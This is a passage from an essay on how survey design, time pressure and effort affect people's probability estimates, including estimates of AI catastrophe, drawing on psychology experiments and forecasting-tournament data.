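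The same survey compared two ways of asking about dates. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. On the question about all tasks, the first group's answers reached a 50% chance at 34 years, and the second group's at 17. The difference was in the same direction in 2016 and 2022.

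Most questions about AI catastrophe with a deadline, such as "by 2100", fix the year and ask for the probability. If the pattern carries over to these questions, they produce lower estimates than asking when the risk will reach, say, 10%. A factor of two in years is much smaller than a factor of 600,000, but the two can't be compared directly because the AI researchers were choosing dates for something most of them expected to happen, while the public was choosing between degrees of "very unlikely", where it is easy to add another zero.

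### "Fifty-fifty"

Some people who answer 50% on a survey have no probability in mind. They may mean "it's fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of "I have no idea", as the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin explained in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999). Such answers produce a spike at 50, even for events whose probability is plainly much lower. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues later found that the spike shrinks when respondents can see a scale from 0 to 100%, which reminds them to give a quantity.

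A few people who answer 50% to mean "don't know" can distort an average. If 90 people give AI extinction a 2% chance and ten others write 50% because they don't know, the mean is 6.8%, more than three times what the people with an opinion believe, while the median is still 2%. The means in the AI Impacts survey were two to three times the medians, and "don't know" answers could account for some of that gap. Nobody can tell how much from the averages alone, because some AI researchers sincerely believe the chance is about 50%.

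When a survey offers brackets, people without an opinion can still choose the middle one. Grace and colleagues asked whether an argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own improvement, was broadly correct. The median answer in 2016, 2022 and 2023 was "even chance (41-60%)". Yet the respondents put only a 10% chance on AI becoming vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of matching them. The two questions are not equivalent, but the contrast between the answers makes it doubtful that every "even chance" was a considered estimate. The same doubt applies to the Harvard audience whose median fell in the 40–60% bracket.

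Survey designers can explain the scale before they use it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told respondents that 50% means an event is "equally likely as unlikely" to occur, and that anything lower means it is more likely not to happen. An explicit "don't know" option would help more, because people without an opinion could choose it instead of a number.

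### Open questions

Asking people about the risk of extinction from AI suggests AI to them as a possible cause. For its report *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), the research organisation Rethink Priorities instead asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It compared their answers with those from a 2023 YouGov poll in which people picked up to three causes from a list.

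| Cause | Wrote it unprompted | Picked it from YouGov's list |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Most people in the YouGov poll seem to have picked only two causes, which should lower every figure in its column. The figure for AI nevertheless almost doubled. (The figure for nuclear war rose too, but many people in the other survey had written only "war", which the researchers counted separately.) Rethink Priorities offers two speculative explanations. People may not think of AI unprompted but find it plausible once they see it on a list, or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly.

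Asking for a probability makes AI look even more prominent. In an earlier survey by Rethink Priorities, the median American put the chance of AI causing extinction before 2100 at about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. The college graduates in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a median of 2% for the same event and date. Even when two surveys both ask the public for a percentage, their medians can be more than seven times apart, though these two also differed in sample and wording.

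AI researchers also rarely bring up extinction unprompted. In summer 2024, Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them what worried them most about AI, and only 3% gave an answer about existential risk. The team published the survey as *Visions, values, voices* (2025). In a later article for a wider audience, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Responsible AI UK), the team answered the title question with "Our survey suggests not".

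That conclusion goes too far, because the 3% is the share of researchers for whom existential risk comes first. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. In the AI Impacts survey, more than half of respondents thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality each deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Grace also notes that O'Donovan's survey had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for hers. The open question is better for learning what concerns researchers, but it doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is.

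### A dispute over scenarios

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts who regularly answer questions about AI progress. One question described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" scenarios for progress by the end of 2030. The institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. An online critic objected to the scenarios and to the word "chance".

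In the slow scenario, AI can book a family holiday, make a song as good as a record label's, and do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The critic thought this was far too much progress for the lowest option and complained that respondents could not choose anything less. One of the report's authors replied that respondents had to pick the scenario that would best match reality, so anyone who expected less progress could still choose "slow". The author added that other people had made the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already come true.

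The reply answers the complaint about the missing option but doesn't rule out a framing effect, because calling a scenario "slow" and placing it at the bottom may change what people regard as normal. The critic cited the gap between tasks and occupations to argue that a framing effect can go unnoticed until researchers ask the question in two ways. The author agreed that framing matters and said the panel included tests of it.

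The objection to "chance" was that the institute had asked for a forecast of a vote, namely what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another sees a 23% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that everyone chooses "rapid", and expects that otherwise nobody will. Both can answer 23%, but only the second thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance.

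The author defended the method because it lets the institute reward accuracy. Nobody can objectively measure which of three long descriptions fits the world best, but the institute can count the panelists' votes in 2030. The institute nevertheless corrected the report by early December 2025. The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

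## What time pressure does to judgment and confidence

People can misread a question or round their answer even when they aren't in a hurry, so psychologists isolate the effect of haste by asking questions with known answers and shortening the time allowed. They record how often people are right and how confident they are, usually as the probability people give to their own answer being right. A deadline can lower accuracy without harming calibration if, for example, people who get only 60% of answers right also report 60% confidence.

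### Gathering evidence up to a threshold

The standard account of fast decisions is the evidence-accumulation model. Starns and Heathcote (2021) trace its simplest form to a 1960 proposal about how people choose between two things they see. They say memory researchers are slowly adopting such models in place of older ones that ignore how long people take to decide.

Suppose someone has to say which of two cities has more inhabitants. They remember that one has a large port, which counts in its favour, then that the other has an underground railway, which counts against it. The model treats this as a running total that starts at zero and changes a little at each step:

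New total = old total + drift + noise

The drift, d, is the average movement per step towards the right answer. It is large for easy questions and close to zero for hard ones. The noise is random and can push the total either way. The person stops as soon as the total is a distance A from zero and chooses the answer on that side. A is the threshold, the amount of evidence they require before they commit themselves. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per step, then to a close approximation:

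Chance of being right = 1 / (1 + e^(−2dA))

People who face a deadline can't wait for as much evidence, so they lower the threshold of evidence at which they decide. With a drift of 0.1 and a threshold of 10, they are right 88% of the time and take an average of 76 steps. Halving the threshold to 5 reduces the average time by 70%, to 23 steps, and accuracy by 15 percentage points, to 73%. The last part of a long deliberation therefore adds much less accuracy per step than the first.

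The model also explains why slow answers are often worse than fast ones, even though extra time helps. On a hard question the drift is small, so the total takes longer to reach an answer and is more likely to end up on the wrong side. Comparing one person's fast and slow answers therefore mostly means comparing easy questions with hard ones, so researchers have to set the time limit themselves to measure the effect of extra time.

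### Confidence that forms after the choice

In this simple version, the total always equals the threshold at the moment of choice, so people would be equally confident in all their answers. In practice they are usually more confident when they are right. Timothy Pleskac and Jerome Busemeyer proposed an explanation in 2010, which they called two-stage dynamic signal detection. In the first stage, people accumulate evidence up to the threshold and choose. In the second, they go on accumulating evidence for a while and then turn the new total into a confidence rating. If the second stage lasts T steps, the evidence for the chosen answer when they rate their confidence is, on average:

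- After a right choice: A + dT
- After a wrong choice: A − dT

Evidence that arrives after the choice tends to support it if it was right and undermine it if it was wrong. If the hurried person has a threshold of 5 and the second stage lasts 25 steps, the average total grows to 7.5 after a right choice and shrinks to 2.5 after a wrong one. On this question, a well-calibrated person would be 73% confident at the moment of choice in both cases. With those later totals, their confidence would rise to 82% if they were right and fall to 62% if they were wrong.

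The gap between the two averages is 2dT, which doesn't depend on the threshold. So a deadline on the choice alone need not harm discrimination, because people can compensate by taking longer over the rating. Pleskac and Busemeyer had people compare the lengths of lines and the populations of cities. When participants were told to choose fast, they spent longer on their confidence ratings, and the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better. A survey respondent who has to give a probability straight away has no second stage in which to compensate.

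The model predicts that a deadline will lower accuracy, but that it will cause overconfidence only if people fail to lower their confidence to match. In the example, a total of 10 justifies 88% confidence and a total of 5 justifies 73%. People who notice that they have less evidence and report 73% will stay calibrated, while those who say 88% whenever they feel they have decided will be overconfident by 15 points.

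Adjusting is difficult because the right percentage also depends on how hard the question is, which people can only guess. If the drift is 0.05 instead of 0.1, a total of 5 justifies only 62%. Anyone who turns evidence into confidence the same way for every question will be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, found this pattern when people compared things by eye, and noted that earlier researchers had found it with general-knowledge questions. Discrimination was also worse on the harder comparisons.

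There is good evidence for the second stage. The three experiments in *Post choice information integration* (2015) varied whether people could still see the relevant information after choosing, and this changed how well their confidence separated right choices from wrong ones. But the 2010 model is probably incomplete. Hellmann (2023) compared it with several rivals in two visual tasks, and only a newer model accounted acceptably for choices, confidence and timing together. In that model, people continue to gather evidence after the choice, as Pleskac and Busemeyer proposed, while also judging how reliable the information is. If people do the same with questions about the world, they should be able to partly adjust their confidence for difficulty.

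### Experiments with a deadline

*Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* (Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest laboratory match to a survey about AI risk, an experiment that asks for probabilities. Students learned small causal systems, such as one where low interest rates and high trade deficits each cause low retirement savings. They saw 32 example cases of each system, which determined the correct probabilities. They then estimated, for example, how likely savings were to be low if interest rates were low and trade deficits were normal. Each student answered 81 questions three times, with limits of 6, 9 and 20 seconds per question.

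Students' answers were off from the correct probability by an average of 14.5 percentage points at 6 seconds, 13.8 at 9 seconds and 12.6 at 20 seconds. Answering "50%" to everything would have been off by 18 points. The difference between the two shorter limits could be chance, but the improvement at 20 seconds was statistically clear. Still, more than tripling the time from 6 to 20 seconds reduced the average error by only about two points.

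Much of the loss came from answers that were too close to 50%. On the questions where the researchers measured it, this pull towards 50% averaged 6.4 points at 6 seconds and about 4.9 at the longer limits. The shorter deadline therefore made answers more underconfident, whereas people usually worry about overconfidence. When Kolvoort and colleagues repeated the experiment online and also asked for confidence ratings, accuracy again fell under the shorter limits, but the deadlines had no clear effect on the pull. People who felt unsure gave answers nearer to 50%, whatever the deadline. About 5% of all answers across the two experiments were almost exactly 50%, and the deadline didn't affect that share either.

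Extra time did not reduce two errors of logic, one of which involves rival explanations. If a friend has a headache and the only possible causes are flu and alcohol, learning that the friend was drinking last night should make flu less likely. In an equivalent question, the probability should have dropped from 71% to 60%, but students raised their answers by about five points on average. They were just as wrong with 20 seconds as with 6. A few more seconds of thought won't correct this kind of mistake without a better method.

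These results describe only people who could do the task, because the researchers had decided beforehand to exclude anyone whose average error exceeded 18 points. This rule removed 15 of the 41 students and 20 of the 37 people in the online version.

*Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* reports an experiment that measured how time limits affect accuracy and confidence on Raven's matrices, puzzles in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern. Compared with unlimited time, a ten-minute limit lowered accuracy by 0.59 standard deviations and confidence by 0.69, so people evidently noticed that they were doing worse. Even a 20-minute limit, which was enough for most people to finish comfortably, lowered both, so some of the harm may come from knowing there is a limit.

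People don't always notice when time pressure makes them less accurate. In *Math Anxiety and Metacognition*, a 2026 experiment with about 200 participants, time pressure cut the average time from 63 to 51 seconds and the success rate from 73.8% to 67.9%. Every group was overconfident, and the change in confidence fell just short of statistical significance. If confidence stayed the same, time pressure increased overconfidence by about six percentage points, but a result this close to the cut-off doesn't establish whether it did.

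Yang, Thompson and Bland (2012) measured nurses' calibration directly in *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*. In the study, 63 student nurses and 34 experienced nurses assessed 25 simulated patients based on real hospital cases. For each patient, they saw five readings, such as heart rate and blood pressure, judged whether the patient was at risk of a critical event, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They had 20 seconds per patient for the first 12 and no time limit for the other 13.

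The time limit made no measurable difference to the nurses' accuracy and had little effect on their calibration. It made them more confident about easy cases and less confident about difficult ones, which is a sensible adjustment. Experience mattered more than the time limit, because it raised confidence without improving accuracy on this task. Both groups were right about 74% of the time, but average confidence was 80 among the experienced nurses, who averaged twelve years on the wards, and 73 among the students.

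The design makes the result about time hard to interpret. All the nurses saw the timed patients first and a different set of patients untimed, so practice, fatigue or differences between the two sets could have hidden an effect. Twenty seconds may also be enough time for five readings. Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that critical care nurses make a judgment or decision every 30 seconds.

Together, the experiments firmly support the claim that time pressure reduces accuracy, at least when the limit is tight enough to matter, but not the common belief that it makes people overconfident. Deadlines often make people feel less sure, sometimes much less. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, people who looked up answers to medical questions were 46% more confident under low time pressure than under high.

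### When more information adds only confidence

Although haste often lowers confidence, extra thought may raise it too far. In a classic 1965 study, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 clinical psychologists and students the life story of a real patient in four instalments. After each one, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the patient's behaviour and attitudes and said how likely they were to be right. They would have scored 20% by guessing. After the first instalment they scored 26% and expected 33%. By the last they scored 28% and expected 53%. Their accuracy had barely improved, but their overconfidence had more than tripled, from 7 percentage points to 25.

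Paul Slovic found the same with experienced horse-race handicappers. According to Collins in *Additional information*, when they saw five facts about each horse, they picked the winner 17% of the time and expected to do so 19% of the time, which is good calibration. Their accuracy was still 17% with ten facts and with 40, but the accuracy they expected rose to 24% and then to more than 30%. Collins also describes a study of basketball predictions in which additional information made people less accurate.

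Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, studied people who knew college football well. As participants received more information about a game, their confidence rose even when their accuracy did not (described in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate*, 2011). Tsai and colleagues concluded that people fail to allow for their limited ability to use extra information. Someone who can weigh perhaps half a dozen facts together will still feel better informed with 40.

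Accumulation models can reproduce this if the drift is towards the wrong answer, as it will be when most of what someone remembers about a question is misleading. With a drift of 0.1 in that direction, a hasty person with a threshold of 5 is right 27% of the time, while a patient person with a threshold of 10 is right only 12% of the time, despite having twice as much evidence for the answer they choose. Longer thought improves accuracy only if the evidence people sample favours the right answer on balance.

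People can also bias the sample themselves. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suggested that people rely more on considerations that fit the answer they prefer. They might gradually steer their memory search towards supporting evidence, or favour that evidence later, when they decide how confident to be. In one of the experiments, people who had to write down a reason against their answer became better calibrated, but people who wrote a reason in its favour did not. So spending ten minutes collecting arguments for a first impression may be worse for calibration than spending one minute looking for an objection.

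Research can still help. Oskamp's instalments and Slovic's extra facts contained little that could improve the answers, whereas a forecaster who looks up a base rate may learn something decisive. But the experiments show that people can't judge how much they have learned by how much more confident they feel.

### Averaging two of one's own guesses

People with a little more time can improve an estimate by guessing twice and taking the average. In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight general-knowledge questions and then, without warning, asked for a second, different guess at each. The average of the two was more accurate than either guess. Vul and Pashler estimated the benefit at about a tenth of what people would gain by asking somebody else, rising to about a third in a separate group that gave their second guess three weeks later. A preregistered replication,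 *Measuring the crowd within again*, found that averaging helped both immediately and after three weeks.

The reason is arithmetic. For any two guesses:

Squared error of the average = mean of the two squared errors − (half the gap between the guesses)²

Suppose the true figure is 30% and someone guesses 24% and later 44%. The errors are 6 and 14 points, so the squared errors are 36 and 196, with a mean of 116. The average guess, 34%, is off by 4 points, so its squared error is 16. That is 100 less than the mean, and 100 is the square of half the gap between the guesses. Here the average is better than both guesses because they fell on opposite sides of the truth. If the guesses had been 40% and 50%, the average of 45% would have been worse than the first guess, but its squared error would still have been lower than the expected squared error from picking one of the two at random.

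The same rule applies to the Brier score whether or not the event occurs, but the two-outcome form doubles the gain because it counts each squared error twice. A person who wavers between 5% and 15% and says 10% will score 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 better than they would on average by picking one of the two figures at random.

The gain from averaging two guesses depends on how much they differ. If r is the correlation between their random errors, averaging leaves (1 + r)/2 of the squared error that noise causes. That error falls by half if the random errors are uncorrelated, but by only a tenth if their correlation is 0.8. Herzog and Hertwig (2014) suggest that a delay between guesses helps because people forget their first guess and the facts they based it on, so they partly start afresh.

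Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to get that independence without the wait. They asked people to date historical events, then told some of them to assume their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to give a new one. The average of their two answers was 4.1% more accurate than the first, compared with 0.3% for people who just guessed again, according to a summary in The Psychologist. A 4.1% gain would reduce a 50-year error to about 48 years. The technique helped 72% of those who used it.

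Even that small advantage is disputed. *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement* points out that people who receive no special instructions often repeat their first answer, and that the difference between the groups disappears on accuracy measures that repetition doesn't affect. The critics accept that averaging helps and deny only that people need to argue with themselves first. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) list eight papers, published between 1932 and 2013, as evidence that averaging helps.

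People can also get a different second guess by answering as somebody else would. In *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom*, this improved the average for 93 of 150 people in one experiment and 24 of 28 in another, though it was no better than averaging the guesses of two people. Expertise can remove the benefit of averaging one's own guesses. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, showed people between 50 and 100 asterisks and asked how many there were. Averaging helped beginners, but after 12 practice rounds with feedback people gave nearly the same answer each time, so averaging had little noise left to remove.

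Even specialists' estimates of AI risk can be very noisy. Paul Christiano has warned that he might say 33% one day and 66% another. Averaging two guesses from the same person reduces this kind of variation, but it doesn't remove an error that both guesses share. If a percentage scale leads someone to answer 2% when they would otherwise have said one in a million, they will probably do so again three weeks later.

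### From laboratory questions to AI catastrophe

The laboratory tasks are a fair model of a survey about AI risk in one respect. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey had perhaps half a minute to two minutes per question, and they had to answer from memory. Most of the experiments compare seconds with more seconds, or minutes with more minutes, so they show how a rushed survey answer might differ from a slightly less rushed one. Researchers can't infer from the gain between 6 and 20 seconds how much 50 hours of research would add. They need forecasting tournaments to measure that, because participants work on the same questions for weeks.

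In these tasks, there was also good reason to expect the evidence in the accumulation model to drift towards the right answer. Kolvoort and colleagues' students had studied 32 cases of each system before they estimated anything, and the nurses had training and five readings with a known link to patients' survival. A person who thinks about AI catastrophe instead samples arguments, analogies and other people's opinions, and nobody has checked whether these point the right way on balance. More time will probably make the person's estimate steadier, but it might settle on a wrong answer.

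People who estimate the risk of extinction also get no feedback, because no answer will arrive in time for them to learn from it. Feedback has had mixed results on other tasks. *Individual differences in overconfidence* cites a study in which feedback on a forecasting task reduced overconfidence, even after the feedback had stopped. But in *Overconfidence*, an experiment with 150 people, immediate feedback on general-knowledge questions had no significant effect, though calibration on the hard questions improved in later rounds.

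Most of the experiments also asked people to choose between given answers, where someone who knows nothing should have a set level of confidence, such as 50% when there are two options. Advice to be less confident is clear in these tasks because it means moving towards that number. Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that overconfidence often comes from neglecting missing evidence, and found that asking people to consider what they didn't know lowered their confidence where it was too high. Someone who has just given AI extinction a 1% chance could also consider how much they don't know about future AI systems, but they would then have to decide whether to raise or lower their estimate. If they drifted towards 50%, as unsure people did in the probability experiment, a shift of just 1.5 percentage points would more than double their estimate. There is no record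 of similar cases to show whether the new estimate would be more accurate.

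## Effort and accuracy in forecasting tournaments

From 2011 to 2015, five university teams competed to produce the most accurate forecasts in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and recorded their predictions and how they worked. Mellers and colleagues, who belonged to that team, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts from the first two years to find out how accurate forecasters differed from the rest. The 743 forecasters they studied had all taken part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. They earned $150 for the first year and $250 for the second regardless of their accuracy, so they could choose how hard to work.

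### Time spent on a question

In the second year the researchers recorded deliberation time, meaning how long each person viewed a question before entering a forecast. They averaged the logarithms of these times across questions so that a few very long visits would not dominate. The measure is crude because it leaves out anything a forecaster had already read about the subject and presumably includes time when the page was open but nobody was reading it.

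The paper is also unclear about how long people took. Its text gives an average of 3.60 minutes, but a table labels the same figure as seconds. If 3.60 is the natural logarithm of a time in seconds, the typical visit lasted about 37 seconds. Either way, most of these forecasters spent at most a few minutes on the page, so the data can't show how hours of research would affect accuracy.

People who spent longer deliberating tended to be more accurate. The correlation between deliberation time and the Brier score, where lower is better, was −0.30. Mellers and colleagues adjusted the scores for question difficulty, so nobody gained by choosing easy questions.

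| Characteristic | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question | −0.49 |
| Deliberation time | −0.30 |
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Intelligence (several tests combined) | −0.22 |
| Political knowledge (two tests combined) | −0.22 |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | −0.17 |
| Open-minded thinking | −0.10 |
| Number of questions attempted | 0.07 (not significant) |

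A correlation of −0.30 means that deliberation time accounts for about 9% of the variation in accuracy between people. Some of that overlaps with other characteristics; for example, people in teams spent longer on each question. When the researchers put all eight characteristics into one regression, the coefficient for deliberation time shrank to −0.13, while the one for forecasts per question was −0.45. We would therefore expect someone one standard deviation above average in deliberation time, and average in everything else, to score around the 55th percentile, compared with around the 67th for someone equally far above average only in forecasts per question.

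AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* concludes from these data that "effort helps". The correlation doesn't establish this, though it may be true, because forecasters chose how long to spend. Keen forecasters may stay longer on the page and also follow the news more closely, which would make them more accurate even if their visits were shorter. Skilled forecasters may stay longer because they know what to look for, in which case ten extra minutes would help a less skilled forecaster less.

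Measured ability doesn't seem to be the main reason that people who deliberated longer forecast more accurately, since deliberation time was almost unrelated to political knowledge and to scores on the Raven's matrices puzzles. But people who took longer over the puzzles also tended to be better forecasters (a correlation of −0.12). Time spent on puzzles can't improve a forecast about Greek debt, so deliberation time may partly reflect a general habit of taking care. The researchers would have had to assign deliberation time at random to find out how ten more minutes would affect a given person's accuracy.

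### An hour of training and a team

The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned forecasters to training and teams, as Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) reported in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. The training took about an hour and taught people to look for comparable past cases and their base rates, average several estimates, and watch for errors such as wishful thinking. Teams had about 15 members, who shared news articles on a website and criticised one another's reasoning.

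Training and teams both improved accuracy. If each comparison split the forecasters evenly, the correlations of −0.17 and −0.30 correspond to gains of about 0.35 standard deviations from training and 0.63 from teams. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) report in *Small steps to accuracy* that the training improved accuracy by roughly 8–10% in each of the four seasons. In a blog post that accompanies the AI Impacts page, Kokotajlo (2019) quotes a figure of 23% for teams compared with individuals.

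These forecasters attempted about 60 questions a year, so an hour of training at the start of each season came to about a minute per question. The benefit was very large for the time spent, and the effect of training is better evidence than the correlation with deliberation time because the researchers chose who received the training. Trained forecasters spent hardly any longer on each question (a correlation of 0.06), so the training did not work mainly by slowing people down. Kokotajlo notes that they made more forecasts per question, but the training also seems to have helped directly.

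Working in teams made forecasters deliberate longer. Mellers and colleagues estimated that this accounted for about a quarter of the teams' advantage in accuracy, in a model that included only teamwork and deliberation time. But the estimate assumes that the extra time itself made people more accurate. A forecaster who reads an article from a teammate spends longer on the question and also learns something, and the data can't separate the effect of the time from the effect of the information.

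*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a later reanalysis, disputes the 2014 paper's interpretation of these effects. It uses item response theory, which estimates people's underlying ability from their answers, and argues that uncontrolled differences in method affected the original conclusions. This is a reason for caution about claiming that training and teams made people better forecasters in general, but less of a reason to doubt that trained people got better scores, since that result recurred every year.

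Some of the training's lessons may have mattered more than others. Trained forecasters could tag their explanations with the principles they used, and Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) analysed these tags in *Developing expert political judgment*. Forecasts tagged "comparison classes" (sets of similar past cases) averaged a Brier score of 0.17, according to AI Impacts, while the next best tag averaged 0.26. People may have used the "comparison classes" tag mostly on questions with obvious precedents, which are easier to forecast. The advice to use comparison classes is also hardest to follow on questions like AI catastrophe, where people disagree about what counts as a similar case.

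### Frequent, small revisions

Mellers and colleagues found that how often people revised their forecasts predicted accuracy better than anything else they measured. Atanasov and colleagues studied revisions more closely, using all four years of the tournament and 515 people who worked alone and had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. On average, these people made two forecasts per question, and a typical revision changed the probability by 20 percentage points. Superforecasters made about five forecasts per question, and their typical revision was 11 points.

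The researchers divided people into four groups by how often and how far they revised their forecasts on half of the questions, then scored them on the other half. The table splits each group's Brier score into calibration and discrimination. The uncertainty term was 0.583 for everyone.

| Revisions | Brier score | Calibration term (lower is better) | Discrimination term (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
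| Large, infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |
| Small, infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large, frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |

People who made frequent, small revisions scored 0.14 points better than those who made large, infrequent ones. About 85% of that difference came from discrimination. They were also better calibrated, but even the worst group lost only 0.023 points to miscalibration, so recalibrating the weaker forecasters' probabilities would have reduced the difference only slightly.

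Frequent revisions and small revisions were both associated with accuracy, but for different reasons. People who revised often were no better than others on their first forecasts but much better on their last. They also logged in more and clicked on more news links. Their gain over other forecasters is the tournament's best evidence that continued work improves accuracy, but it is still a correlation. The questions also stayed open for a median of 81 days, during which relevant news kept arriving. The AI researchers who took the AI Impacts survey answered once and could not revise.

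People who made small revisions, by contrast, were more accurate from the start and had less to correct. They scored higher on intelligence tests but did not put in more visible effort. Telling someone to make smaller revisions would probably make their forecasts less accurate. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everybody's forecasts with revisions up to 30% smaller, the final scores got worse by as much as 4%. Making the revisions 20–30% larger improved the scores by 0.3%.

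Skill can also outweigh the advantage of forecasting much closer to the event. Kokotajlo reports that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead, though the superforecasters also worked in teams and revised their forecasts more often.

### Less bias, more information or less noise

A forecaster can improve in three ways: by reducing bias, using more information, and reducing noise. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low, such as giving coups a 20% chance on average when they happen 10% of the time. Using more information makes forecasts rise and fall with things that affect the outcome, so that, for example, the countries where coups do happen get higher probabilities. An example of noise is giving the same country 10% on Monday and 30% on Thursday, with no relevant news in between.

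In 2021 Ville Satopää, of the business school INSEAD, and his colleagues published a statistical model that estimates all three from forecasts and outcomes. The model treats an outcome as the result of many signals. Forecasters pick up some of these, but they also react to irrelevant ones. Variation in the forecasts that matches the outcomes counts as information, and the rest counts as noise. Noise harms discrimination by scrambling the order of the forecasts, and it harms calibration by pushing some of them closer to 0 or 100% than the evidence justifies.

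The researchers applied the model to training, teams and "tracking", which meant putting each year's best forecasters together in elite teams. According to a summary in INSEAD Knowledge, the Good Judgment Project had introduced all three to reduce bias, but only teams did. Teams and tracking increased information. All three reduced noise, and this reduction accounted for about half of the total gain in accuracy, though the exact share depends on the model's assumptions. The training was an hour of lessons on how to avoid biases, yet it seems to have helped mainly by making people more consistent.

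This is encouraging for anyone who has to give a quick estimate. In ten minutes, a person can't gather much information but can start from a base rate or average several guesses, both of which should reduce noise. Researchers who applied the same model to crowds found that simple averaging also worked almost entirely by reducing noise. On questions about AI catastrophe, less noise would bring people's estimates closer together even if they shared a bias, so agreement alone wouldn't show that the estimates had become more accurate.

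### Fast and slow answers compared

None of these studies compares the same person's quick and slow answers. For *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues collected such answers to train AI systems. In one task, people gave the probability that a statement about quantities was true, such as "A blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg." They answered within 15 seconds, then had another 60 seconds to change their answer, and then another 180. In a second task, they judged claims by American politicians and journalists in stages of 30, 90 and 360 seconds, and could use a search engine.

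The slow answers were significantly more accurate, but by less than the researchers had hoped. Many people began at 50% and grew more confident in one direction or the other, much as students in the laboratory moved away from 50% when they had more time. Confident first answers were less likely to change. Evans and colleagues also found that many questions were too easy or too hard for more thought to help. People were almost certain about the easy ones and still close to 50% on the hard ones at the end.

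Philip Tetlock, who led the Good Judgment Project with Barbara Mellers, gives advice that fits this pattern. In Kokotajlo's summary, forecasters should not waste time on questions that a rule of thumb can nearly answer, or on those where even elaborate models can't beat random guessing. The value of extra time depends on the question, so an average over many questions may not apply to AI catastrophe. Evans and colleagues also used statements whose answers already existed, and people could search for evidence about the politicians' claims, whereas nobody can look up how a forecast will turn out.

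The nearest thing to a test of quick answers on real forecasts is a yearly contest that Scott Alexander runs on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The *2023 Prediction Contest* asked readers for the probabilities of 50 events in the coming year and offered two ways to enter. In Blind Mode, people could research each question for at most five minutes and could not look at prediction markets or other entries. In Full Mode, they could use any source for as long as they liked. Alexander expected Blind Mode to take 30 to 60 minutes in all, or 36 to 72 seconds per question, which is close to the pace of the AI Impacts survey.

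About 3,300 people entered Blind Mode and 460 entered Full Mode. Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) that the two groups had almost identical median scores, which he could not explain.

The result is odd because Full Mode closed three weeks later, which gave entrants more news to work with. Alexander had also published the 3,295 Blind Mode entries, and Astral Codex Ten's *Stage 2 of Prediction Contest* invited people to average them. The average of all participants' forecasts would have placed at the 95th percentile, so a Full Mode entrant could have done very well just by averaging the published entries. Either most people didn't do this or they made the average worse by adjusting it.

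The scoring could also explain why the two medians match. Alexander describes the median participant's score as zero "by definition". If he scored people only against others in the same mode, both medians would be zero however accurate each group was. His surprise at the match suggests that he didn't, but the published account doesn't make this clear.

The contest is weak evidence about effort for other reasons too. People chose their own mode, and nobody checked how long they worked. The Full Mode winner, economist Douglas Campbell, wrote that he "mostly didn't research anything too much" and had consulted the forecasting site Metaculus on a few questions. In *ACX 2023 prediction contest* (2024), another entrant describes submitting a simple aggregate of the Blind Mode answers, which takes some programming but no research into the questions. A high score in Full Mode could therefore come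 from hard work or from borrowing other people's forecasts.

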